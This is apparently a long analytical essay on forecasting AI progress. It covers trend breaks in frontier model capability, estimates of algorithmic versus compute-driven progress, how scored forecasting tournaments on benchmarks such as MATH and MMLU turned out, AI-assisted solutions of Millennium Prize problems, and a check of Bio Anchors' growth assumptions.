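| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5 | September 2025 to June 2026 | 22 |

OpenAI gained another 14 points in the seven months between GPT-4o and o1. Its earlier rate was only 2 points a year, partly because that period begins with GPT-4, which was a big advance. Counting from GPT-3.5, the rate was between 4 and 5 points a year. Anthropic's rate barely changed in 2024, as nostalgebraist says.

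Anthropic's later break is harder to judge because the last two rows differ by a single model, Claude Fable 5. It came out twelve days after Claude Opus 4.8 and scored almost 5 points higher. Without it, Anthropic's progress sped up by about a fifth.

The cause of that break matters for forecasts. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarises METR's conclusion that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the change. If so, better models will speed up research further and progress should keep accelerating. If Anthropic had merely adopted large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI, the change would be a one-time gain.

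Outsiders can't easily determine what drove Anthropic's gains. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of Anthropic's scores with different selections of models and found that a jump with the larger Mythos models, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fit the data well. If so, part of what looks like faster research in METR's trend line came from a bigger model.

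nostalgebraist's reading has one clear advantage. If AI assistance had given the industry a second doubling, the best scores would now be rising four times as fast as before 2024. Epoch AI finds that they have risen in a roughly straight line since September 2024, at least until the middle of 2026. That doesn't rule out a large contribution from AI research assistants at Anthropic, but it does mean that forecasters shouldn't add the two companies' breaks together.

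### Dividing progress between compute and methods

Trend lines show when progress sped up. To find out how much of that progress came from larger training runs, researchers estimate *algorithmic progress*, which they usually define as the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance.

Anson Ho, Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues published the best-known estimate of how fast language model methods improved in 2024. They collected more than 200 test results of language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a scaling law in which each parameter and each word of training text counts for more in later models. The rate of that increase measures how much methods improved. By this calculation, the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, which means it fell by a factor of about 2.8 each year. The uncertainty range for the halving time is 5 to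 14 months, equivalent to a yearly factor of 5.3 to 1.8. Because the study used loss, it could not include gains from post-training.

Ho and colleagues replaced loss with their capability scale the following year, which brings post-training in. They assumed that

$$C_m = k \ln F_m + b_m$$

where *C<sub>m</sub>* is a model's capability, *F<sub>m</sub>* is its training compute, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b<sub>m</sub>* is the quality of its methods. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes from the same family, which share a recipe and differ mainly in compute. Three generations of Meta's Llama models gave an average of 0.168. With *k* known, they could calculate *b* for every model. Among the leading models it rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of

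$$e^{0.297/0.168} \approx 6$$

each year.

The best models gained about 0.55 units a year in total. Training compute for the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, which adds 0.27 units at this value of *k*, and better methods add 0.30. The two contributions sum to 0.57, close to the total, and methods would account for slightly more than half of the gain.

However, *k* appears in an exponent and is estimated from only twelve models. The oldest Llama family alone would give a yearly factor of 5, the second 4, and Llama 3.1 20. With all the uncertainty included, the yearly factor could be between 1 and 50, and methods could contribute between 0.1 and 0.5 units, or from less than a fifth to about nine tenths of all progress.

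### Catching up with earlier models

A more direct calculation doesn't need *k*. It takes the least training compute any model has used so far to reach each level of capability and measures how fast that minimum falls. For models from 2023 to 2025, with scores from an average of ten benchmarks, the minimum fell by a factor of 16 a year using the median across capability levels, and by a factor of nearly 60 using a weighted average.

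This measures *catch-up*, or how quickly other developers can repeat an achievement cheaply. Catch-up can be much faster than progress at the frontier, because once a strong model exists, developers know that the achievement is possible and can train smaller models on the strong model's answers, as DeepSeek did with R1.

Excluding Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3 lowers the weighted average to 44 and leaves the median at 16, so these two models don't explain most of the high figure. Critics had blamed a few inefficient models like these, which used so much compute for what they could do that almost any later model looks like a great improvement. A bigger problem is that the estimates range from a factor of 2 a year at one capability level to about 30,000 at another. Ho and colleagues got between 2 and 400 from a similar calculation, with a median of about 10, but they trusted it less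 than their main method.

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show what the catch-up figure includes. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute. But it is a reasoning model that writes many more tokens per answer and costs more to run, so higher inference costs offset some of the tenfold saving in training.

### Similar numbers for different things

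Several well-known estimates put algorithmic progress at a factor of 3 or 4 per year. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, argues that this agreement is a coincidence because the estimates measure different things.

Byrnes thinks the eight-month halving time is largely an artefact of two changes whose benefits grow with scale. These were the switch from LSTMs to Transformers and the correction of the scaling law by Hoffmann and colleagues. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM was ten times larger at the scale of 2025 than at the scale of 2018. If developers had adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then changed only the size of their models, the usual method would still record a tenfold gain in algorithms over those seven years, or 39 percent a year, even though the gain came from larger training runs that made better use of the same architecture.

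Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has guessed that methods improve about 4-fold a year. Byrnes suspects that this estimate includes some double counting. For example, a company might buy more chips, find that they spend more time waiting for one another, and then write software that restores the old efficiency. Its engineers may fairly call this a 1.5-fold improvement, but an outsider who has already counted the extra chips at full efficiency would be counting the same gain twice.

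A third estimate, also about threefold a year, is of how fast the price of running a model of a given quality falls. Byrnes attributes most of that fall to small models trained on the output of large ones.

Byrnes guesses that the core learning methods, leaving aside the Transformer and the corrected scaling law, have improved less than tenfold since 2018, or about 30 percent a year. That figure excludes reinforcement learning, tools and the ability to handle images, which Byrnes considers important but doesn't think it makes sense to measure in terms of efficiency. Byrnes has never trained a language model and wrote the piece quickly, so the numbers deserve less trust than the distinctions it draws. The argument about scale is the strongest part because it rests on experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues.

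### A residual

Nearly all these estimates work by subtraction. Researchers measure total progress, estimate how much the growth in training compute should have contributed, and call the rest algorithmic progress. Economists estimate productivity growth the same way, by subtracting the contributions of labour and capital from the growth in output. Researchers can infer from the remainder, called a *residual*, that something other than the measured inputs mattered, but not what it was.

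For language models, the residual includes better architectures, better data, reinforcement learning, longer thinking and training on the output of other models. It also includes measurement errors. Kaplan writes that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train and that public estimates have typically been too high. With Ho and colleagues' value of *k*, overestimating a new model's compute threefold would understate the improvement in methods by 0.18 units, or about seven months' worth. If developers train towards the benchmarks, the residual overstates the improvement, because it counts gains from narrow practice as better algorithms.

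Nanochat, a small open-source language model, matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. It costs about $73 to train, against roughly $43,000 for GPT-2 in 2019, which is a 600-fold saving in seven years. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, code optimisation for 2.5 and better data for 8, but he did not check this breakdown in detail. If it is about right, better data contributed more than any advance that most people would call an algorithm.

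The composition of the residual matters because its parts have different limits. Optimisation has a ceiling, since chips can't be busy more than 100 percent of the time. Replacing the LSTM was a single event, although the benefits grew for years. The share of compute that goes to reinforcement learning can rise quickly from 1 percent but not from 50. A forecaster who extrapolates the total is assuming that new improvements will arrive as fast as old ones run out. Bio Anchors projected the rate of improvement decades ahead and set it too low.

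Kaplan, who led the work on the 2020 scaling law, now says that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Kaplan can see training records whose contents outsiders have to estimate, and the claim agrees with the upper part of Ho and colleagues' range. If so, a forecast based on training compute alone would have missed most of the recent gain. The claim doesn't establish how much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, data or better pretraining.

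### Compute and the discovery of methods

Kaplan also calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The two statements are compatible because laboratories use compute for experiments as well as for final training runs. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker based an argument on this in 2025. In their model, spending on compute leads to better methods, so algorithmic progress speeds up or slows down with compute. Because time horizons and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, they conclude that growth in horizons should be proportional to growth in compute. On this view, the residual would also shrink if companies' spending levelled off.

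It is hard to confirm or refute this with past data. Compute and methods improved together throughout the period, and Ho and colleagues note that this close correlation makes it hard to attribute progress to either one, so they compared models within a single family. Those comparisons isolate the effect of a larger training run with a fixed recipe, but they leave out the compute researchers spent finding that recipe.

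*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) raises the possibility that much algorithmic progress depends on methods that work only at new scales, which small experiments can't discover. In that case, progress could slow considerably if training runs stopped growing, even with many more researchers or AI agents at work. But Davidson also cites evidence against the view that compute strictly limits the search for methods. By METR's account, extra research labour from AI has already roughly doubled the pace at Anthropic without running into a shortage of compute.

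If Whitfill and colleagues are right, forecasters who anchor on compute may predict the overall pace of progress fairly well without knowing which methods will deliver it, as long as compute keeps growing and yielding discoveries at the usual rates. The break in 2024 shows that the second condition can fail, because nothing in the growth of training compute pointed to a doubling in the rate of capability improvement.

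## How scored forecasts of AI progress turned out

To know what people predicted about AI progress, we need forecasts recorded with a number and a date before the outcome was known, because a trend line drawn afterward shows only what someone could have predicted. Tournaments and surveys since 2019 have produced many such forecasts, and enough have come due to compare them with the results.

### Steinhardt's contest

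In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, commissioned a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate probabilities. Contestants predicted the best published score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in each year from 2022 to 2025. They gave a probability distribution for each score, so Steinhardt could check whether the result fell within the range they thought plausible.

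| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | High-school competition problems | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in videos | 73.0% | Somewhat higher |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Recognising images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | Somewhat lower |

The MATH and MMLU results both fell far out in the tails of the contestants' forecast distributions. According to the blog Planned Obsolescence, contestants had thought a MATH score above 20 percent extremely unlikely. Progress on robustness, which the altered images measure, was slower than the contestants predicted. Steinhardt had thought even their MATH forecast was bold, and he believes most researchers in the field expected less.

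The contestants expected a score of about 52 percent on MATH in 2025, so the result came three years early. It also came on the day the question closed. The best score published before then was 6.9 percent, so if the new paper had appeared a day later, the forecast would have counted as 6 points too high instead of 38 points too low. Models had already improved more than the published scores suggested. A model that OpenAI already offered to the public scored 19.1 percent in the same paper, but nobody had published a MATH score for it before.

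### Where the MATH score came from

Hendrycks, Burns, Steinhardt and colleagues (2021) introduced the benchmark in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* and tested four sizes of GPT-2 on it. Accuracy rose from 5.4 percent at 0.1 billion parameters to 6.9 percent at 1.5 billion, or about 1.3 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. At that rate, reaching 40 percent would take 26 more tenfold increases, to about 10<sup>35</sup> parameters. Hendrycks and colleagues called this impractical and concluded that large gains would require new algorithms.

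The model that scored 50.3 percent was Google's Minerva. Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues (*Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models*, 2022) started with PaLM and trained it further on scientific papers and web pages containing formulas. They then added majority voting. They reported scores at each stage for three model sizes, so the sources of the gain can be separated.

| Parameters | PaLM | Added by technical data | Added by majority voting | Final score |
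|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 1.5 | 12.6 | 11.3 | 25.4 |
| 62 billion | 4.4 | 23.2 | 15.8 | 43.4 |
| 540 billion | 8.8 | 24.8 | 16.7 | 50.3 |

A forecast based on parameter count could have predicted only the result in the PaLM column. It would have been close, since extending the GPT-2 trend to 540 billion parameters gives about 10 percent and PaLM scored 8.8 percent. The match is partly luck, because GPT-2 was trained on mathematics problems, while PaLM was given only a few worked examples in its prompt. The other 41.5 percentage points came from better data and more inference compute.

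Training compute would have been no better as an anchor. In *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023*, Steinhardt put the technical data at 5 percent of PaLM's original training text. The largest Minerva was trained on about two thirds of that data, so its training compute rose by only 3 or 4 percent. Someone who tracked pretraining loss on technical text might have noticed the effect of the new data, but not that of voting.

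Size still mattered a great deal. Going from 8 to 540 billion parameters added 7 points to PaLM's score without the technical data and the vote, but 25 points with them. Measuring the effect of size after adding the two techniques, rather than before, would therefore credit much more of the final score to size. A forecast based on parameter count missed both the techniques and the larger gains that large models get from them.

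Lewkowycz and colleagues also checked whether Minerva had memorised solutions. They searched its training pages for 100 problems it had solved with the most confidence and found none of them. When they reworded 20 solved problems or changed the numbers, accuracy did not clearly drop.

Contestants in 2021 could have foreseen part of this. Hendrycks and colleagues had reported that a GPT-2 with 0.1 billion parameters, after training on a large set of exercises, did about as well as a model 130 times larger, which was a strong hint about the value of such data. Voting was harder to foresee, because the paper on it appeared half a year after the contest stopped taking forecasts. The early evidence on chain of thought was misleading, because accuracy fell when Hendrycks and colleagues had models write out a solution before answering. Wei and colleagues later saw a similar loss in the smallest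 PaLM and a large gain in the biggest one, so a forecaster who had tested chain of thought in 2021 would probably have dismissed it.

It is less clear that the contestants failed to anticipate progress by other routes. No plausible increase in model size would have taken the GPT-2 trend to 52 percent by 2025, so they must have expected something else to help, but they were wrong about how soon. A forecaster who used parameter count alone would have missed the progress that came by other routes. Hendrycks and colleagues calculated that forecast but didn't expect it to predict progress. They said new methods would be needed, without giving a date.

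### A forecast built from routes

In July 2022, two weeks after the surprise, Steinhardt and a research group spent an hour forecasting the MATH score for June 2023. They listed what might raise it further and estimated the gain from each. The last column of the table is based on Steinhardt's own review a year later.

| Possible source of gain | Estimate, in points | What happened by June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
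| A better way to choose among answers than voting | 8, at most 25 | Worked, adding about 10, but used training data the contest rules excluded |
| More training on mathematics | About 5 | The new record holder had much less than Minerva |
| Better chain of thought | 3 to 5, possibly 10 | Probably about 8, through training rather than prompting |
| A better-trained base model | About 4 | Happened, with GPT-4 |
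| A larger model | About 2 | Probably happened |

They thought a gain of 21 points was most likely if a large company worked on the problem, and gave a 12 percent chance that nobody would make significant progress. As a check, they extended the past trend of about 2.9 points a month, which would have led to a score of 85 percent. Scores on new benchmarks usually rise quickly at first and then more slowly, so they assumed 60 percent of that pace and got 71 percent. After a small adjustment towards the forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, Steinhardt's final median was 73 percent, and the actual score was 69.6 percent.

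This was much better than the first contest, and most of the sources on the list contributed. But Steinhardt forgot that new models would be trained on more general data, and didn't consider that the next record holder might have less mathematical training than Minerva. The overall number was right partly because these errors offset each other.

It is also hard to credit the list for the improvement. The Metaculus community's median forecast for MATH was 74 percent, and the community did slightly better than Steinhardt over the two benchmarks. Minerva's methods were public by then, and someone who simply extrapolated the past trend at a slower rate would have come within two points of the result.

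GPT-4 scored 86.4 percent on MMLU with an ordinary prompt and no special tuning, above Steinhardt's median forecast of 82 percent. The result was again far outside the distribution forecast by Hypermind's contestants, whose median was 72.5 percent. Steinhardt attributes the gain mainly to scaling up, the familiar route to progress. The contestants had underestimated how much another round of larger training runs would improve performance.

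### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest comparison of specialists and generalists, a forecasting tournament with 169 participants, began the same summer. Some participants were experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons or pandemics, and others were *superforecasters*, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have resolved. The table gives the probability each group assigned to the actual outcome of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension.

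| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An unlikely outcome on one question proves little, but all four outcomes occurred. The questions were not independent, since one general advance in AI could raise the chance of all four. Even if the outcomes were perfectly correlated, the superforecasters' probabilities implied a chance of no more than 2.3 percent that all four would occur, and the experts' no more than 8.6 percent. If the questions had been independent, the chances would have been about one in 32,000 and one in 500.

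The olympiad forecast is the best candidate for a case where forecasters missed progress because it came by another route, since the reasoning models that won the gold medals did not exist in 2022. But the tournament collected only probabilities, not views on where progress would come from, so it's impossible to tell how many participants had allowed for a new method but expected it later.

Some of the error came from forecasters not knowing about a recent result. In the opening round, held mostly in July 2022, superforecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score would be above 55 percent in 2024, although Minerva had just reached 50.3 percent. They raised their forecasts a great deal in the next round, after reading about Minerva and arguing with the experts.

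Participants also underestimated spending on compute, the most popular anchor for forecasts. Planned Obsolescence notes that both groups expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost between $100 million and $180 million. By Epoch AI's estimate, xAI's Grok 4 cost about $490 million to train in 2025. The blog's 2023 forecast that a run would probably pass $1 billion by 2025 looks too high, unless some other run cost twice as much as Grok 4. Neither error came from neglecting another route to progress. Someone who anchored on compute and used the tournament's spending forecasts would have predicted slow progress even if compute had been the only thing that mattered.

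Across all 38 questions, individual participants did no better than two mechanical rules, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, but it did not beat the trend rule. These results give only limited support for extrapolating trends in AI, because part of the rules' success came from questions about slow-moving quantities and rare events that did not happen.

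### The Metaculus tournament

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions on AI progress from Metaculus in 2019. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) examines the 69 that had resolved by June 2023. Overall, the forecasts showed no bias towards fast or slow progress, because underestimates of benchmark scores offset overestimates of computing power and the number of research papers. Forecasters may also have slightly overestimated economic indicators, but chance could explain that.

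If much of the progress came from better methods, benchmarks would rise faster than expected and compute would rise more slowly than expected. But the compute questions are a poor test of this. They covered things like the total power of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, and the price of graphics chips. None of these measures the compute used to train the best models, and participants in the other tournament underestimated how much would be spent on it. Paper counts are weak evidence too, because over six months they depend heavily on conference deadlines.

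The forecasts were not very informative. Their average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for similar questions on the site. A forecaster who called every value in the range equally likely would score zero. Forecasts that were too optimistic were usually far off. Prieto found no common cause for the biggest misses.

### Forecasts for 2025

When the AI Digest ran its survey for 2025, respondents could already see part of the route that had surprised earlier forecasters. OpenAI had released o1, and it announced o3 while the survey was still open. Epoch AI reviewed the forecasts of the 421 respondents, most of whom worked in AI, expected fast progress and worried about its effects.

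| Benchmark | Earlier best score | Median forecast | Result for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

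The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exact. Epoch AI also calls the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but it wrote that before correcting the result from 66.3 to 72.6 percent. OSWorld's makers changed most of its tasks during the year, so scores from before and after the change are hard to compare.

FrontierMath comes close to testing how much a newly revealed route affects forecasts. The best score was 2 percent until OpenAI reported about 24 percent for o3. The median forecast was about 30 percent too low among respondents who answered before the announcement and about 10 percent too high among those who answered afterwards. The overall median was therefore nearly perfect partly because it combined forecasts from people who had not seen o3 with forecasts from people who overreacted to it. The reviewer also overreacted, expecting the score to pass 50 percent comfortably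 by the end of the year.

Even so, the early group predicted most of the rise from a starting score of 2 percent, perhaps because o1 had already led them to expect more progress. The later group had also seen o3, which raised the best score by 22 points and provided evidence of a route to further progress. Even a forecaster who knew nothing about reinforcement learning would have raised their forecast after a jump that large.

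The large miss on Cybench had causes unrelated to reasoning models. Epoch AI found from respondents' written explanations that some had only a vague sense that the benchmark was hard and didn't extend its past trend. Others expected companies to keep quiet about high hacking scores.

Respondents who knew that coding suits reinforcement learning, and that companies tune their models for SWE-bench Verified, argued from these facts for a high score on the benchmark, but their forecasts were too high. Epoch AI doubts that faulty problems were holding scores down, though OpenAI said in February 2026 that many of the tests it had audited rejected correct solutions. Either way, correctly identifying a route to progress did not enable respondents to predict how much the score would rise in a year.

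The forecasts were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. The combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI reached $30.4 billion, almost double the median forecast of $16 billion. The survey gave an outdated starting figure, but Epoch AI calculates that a correct one would have raised a typical forecast to only about $19 billion. Respondents predicted that 2 percent of Americans would name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6 percent did.

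### Separating models from scaffolds

Two months into 2025, *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues) used an explicit formula to forecast scores on three of the same benchmarks. It predicted a model's Elo rating from the model's release date, then the model's benchmark score from that rating. The ratings came from a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one.

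They chose this method after testing six on older data. Among methods that went through the rating, the typical error was about 10 percentage points using release date and about 20 using training compute. Without the rating, the two inputs did about equally well. Release date is a sensible input if several routes are improving at once, because it reflects whatever developers have added by then. But the test covered only 38 models, and some of its periods were as short as two months.

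Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for *low elicitation*, meaning a plain scaffold with basic tools, and *high elicitation*, meaning the best published scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33 percent of SWE-bench Verified with their plain scaffold and 62 percent with the best public one.

| Benchmark | Low elicitation, January 2026 | High elicitation, January 2026 | Best score in Epoch AI's review |
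|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.13 |

The best scores are a fair test only of the high-elicitation forecasts. One of those forecasts was 6 points too high and the other was 16 points too low. Few people had tried to build a good scaffold for Cybench by early 2025, so past results were little guide to what a good one could do, and the two forecasts for Cybench were only 11 points apart. On RE-Bench, the median forecast date for matching human experts was December 2026, with a 95 percent interval that began in August 2025. Models passed that level before the end of 2025, near the early end of that interval.

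Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low, because nearly all the models behind their curves had improved through pretraining and o1 might mark a change. Two of the three forecasts were too low. It's unclear from the results whether this was due to reasoning models, better scaffolds, or both, and the method still overestimated scores on the benchmark where most people expected reasoning models to do especially well.

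### Mathematical prize problems

In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's "Why would you ruin your career?" (September 2026). That equals roughly a hundred years of continuous work by a single agent. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, another of the seven, followed in November and was also made with AI.

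A year earlier, between August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem or give substantial help. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 60 percent by 2040 and that both groups gave about 20 percent by 2030. On Metaculus, 17 forecasters gave a median date of December 2035 for a solution that an AI finds on its own and a journal publishes, with a 26.5 percent chance before 2030 (*When will AI solve a Millennium Problem*, 2024). Forecasters on the same site gave a 38 percent chance that AI would solve the next one solved (isinlor, *Next Millenium Prize Problem solved by AI*, 2020). The only forecast that looks good is the one with the nearest deadline, which gave a 1 percent chance of a solution before July 2025, on a question by clearthis and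 Caracoa.

The questions' wording makes these numbers look worse than they were. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster Dan Mayland notes that the Clay Institute recognises a solution only after it has been published for two years and mathematicians generally accept it. Recognition took seven years for the one problem solved earlier. A similar delay would push recognition for Navier–Stokes to 2033, so the question for 2030 could resolve as "no" although AI had solved the problem in 2026. The panel's 20 percent may partly reflect this delay. Credit is also disputed, which matters for the Metaculus question about an AI working on its own. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

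Mayland gave 40 percent for 2030, twice the panel's median. Most of the difference came from a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who said at the start of 2025 that the company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Press reports later suggested that he meant Navier–Stokes. The date was nearly right and the problem was right, though another company solved it. Hassabis could see the work in progress, which gave him information that wasn't in any trend line.

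Mayland also considered the route, remarking that a problem very hard for people might be fairly easy for a system with massive computation. Forecasters answering the panel's question could reflect such a thought only in their final probability. They can fairly be called late, but it is hard to claim that they had ignored large teams of agents. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, before either proof, the panel had already raised its expectations of AI's impact by 2040.

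### Why forecasts fell short

Excess caution, the simplest explanation, doesn't explain the errors well, because the tournament participants who underestimated AI also overestimated clean technology. Superforecasters predicted that machines would remove 32 times more carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 than the actual amount, and experts predicted 60 times more. Within AI, forecasters were too optimistic about robustness, research papers and SWE-bench Verified. Planned Obsolescence describes a 2016 survey in which AI researchers expected game-playing and robotics to advance faster than they did, and language to advance more slowly. A milder version of the explanation is still plausible, since superforecasters gave the actual result a lower probability than experts did on all four AI questions in the persuasion tournament.

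Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution contestants could enter, which could have made their forecasts look overconfident. The limit made little difference for MATH. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, about $2,500 for a forecast without the limit, and Minerva's 2022 score of 50.3 percent was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026. Eli Lifland, a contestant who had found the limit frustrating, thought there was a 90 percent chance that the score would have been above his range even without it. On MMLU, where the miss was smaller, he thought there was a 40 percent chance that the result would have been within his range if he could have chosen any width.

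A better explanation for the miss on MATH is that the benchmark was new. Contestants had scores for a handful of models from a single paper, and few people had yet tried to do well on it. *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* describes how scores on a new benchmark often leap and then slow down. Someone who knew this in 2021 could have allowed for a score of 50 percent without knowing how models would reach it. The 2025 survey also supports this explanation. Its respondents had more history to work with and no limit on their ranges, and between 70 and 87 percent of their 80 percent intervals contained the result, depending on the benchmark. But history is not enough by itself, since MMLU had two years of scores behind it by the summer of 2022 and Hypermind's contestants still missed it for a second time.

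It is difficult to tell whether forecasts miss because they leave out a route to progress or because the benchmark has little history. Scores on a new benchmark often leap when somebody first applies existing methods to it, as Minerva did with training on technical text and majority voting. The two explanations imply different results once a benchmark is established. If lack of history were the only problem, forecasts should then become accurate and stay accurate until scores approach the maximum. If neglected routes also matter, forecasts should miss again when a new method arrives. The early FrontierMath forecasts did, though by less than the first MATH forecast.

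The cause is reasonably clear for four of the large underestimates on benchmarks. On MATH in 2022, better data and voting supplied most of the gain. On MMLU that year, the last 7.5 points came from Chinchilla's better split of Gopher's compute budget between parameters and training data. Watching parameter count would have misled a forecaster in both cases. GPT-4's score on MMLU in 2023 came mostly from a larger training run, which a compute-based forecast could have included. The Cybench forecasters neglected the benchmark's own trend and misjudged what companies would publish. Four cases are too few for a percentage, and they include only misses that attracted a post-mortem. But they don't support the idea that forecasters usually miss because they watch the wrong source of progress, since about as often they underestimated a trend they could already see.

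## Long-range forecasts built on training compute

Most of the scored forecasts looked only a few years ahead. Over thirty years, a modest error in a growth rate puts the predicted date off by decades, and a new method has much more time to replace the old one. Bio Anchors, the report Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy, is the best-known forecast on this timescale, and critics have examined its assumptions closely.

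### How Bio Anchors reaches a date

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated when a developer could afford to train *transformative AI*. Cotra defined this as a model that, running in many copies, would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

Nobody knew how much computation that would take. Cotra treated the human brain as proof that a general intelligence can be trained, and asked how much computation had gone into "training" it. The table gives the six ways she answered this, with figures from Epoch AI's summary.

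| Anchor | What training would take | Median, in operations | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The brain's computation from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | A network with the brain's processing power that gets feedback within about 17 minutes | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% |
| Genome | The same processing power, but only as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% |
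| Neural network, medium horizon | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% |
| Evolution | All computation by nervous systems since the first neurons | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all six are much too low. For the neural network anchors, the calculation is roughly

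$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times n$$

where *F* is the number of operations the model performs while taking in as much information as a person does in one second, *n* is the number of examples it needs, and *H* is the *effective horizon length*. This is how many seconds' worth of experience it takes to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. Cotra considered *H* the most uncertain number in the report. It is a cost of training and should not be confused with METR's time horizon.

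The second step projects what developers will be able to afford. Cotra assumed that from 2025 spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the largest country's GDP. The price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the computation required every two to three years. The forecast date is when developers can first afford the computation they need. This gave a 50 percent chance of transformative AI by 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050, and about an 8 percent chance before 2030.

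### Checking the growth rates

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares these assumptions with what happened, using figures from John Crox, who had checked a later model against Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. According to Crox's audit, effective compute grew by a factor of 10.7 a year, while Cotra's forecast implied a factor of 3.6. Training compute alone grew by a factor of 3.6 a year. Methods also became 3 times as efficient each year, a gain of 200 percent, while Cotra had expected about 30 percent.

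GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, had taken about 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. The middle of Cotra's range was around 10<sup>35</sup>, twelve orders of magnitude higher. If effective compute multiplies by *g* each year, closing that gap takes

$$\frac{12}{\log_{10} g}$$

years, which is 21.6 years at the audit's lower rate and 11.7 at its higher one.

| Assumption | Growth per year | Years to close the gap | Date, from 2020 |
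|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's rates for the years after 2025 | 2.5 times | 31 | 2051 |
| Cotra's rate according to the audit | 3.6 times | 21.6 | 2042 |
| Cotra's later rates, with only algorithmic progress corrected | 5.6 times | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch AI's data | 10.7 times | 11.7 | 2032 |

The first row is included because the audit's 3.6 is hard to reconcile with Cotra's long-run assumptions. Those assumptions multiply to growth of about 2.5 times a year, which is also the figure Crox gives for the later model. Cotra expected spending to rise faster before 2025, which may explain part of the difference. Growth at 2.5 times a year leads almost exactly to her median date, but the match is partly luck, because her model includes both that early rise and limits on later growth.

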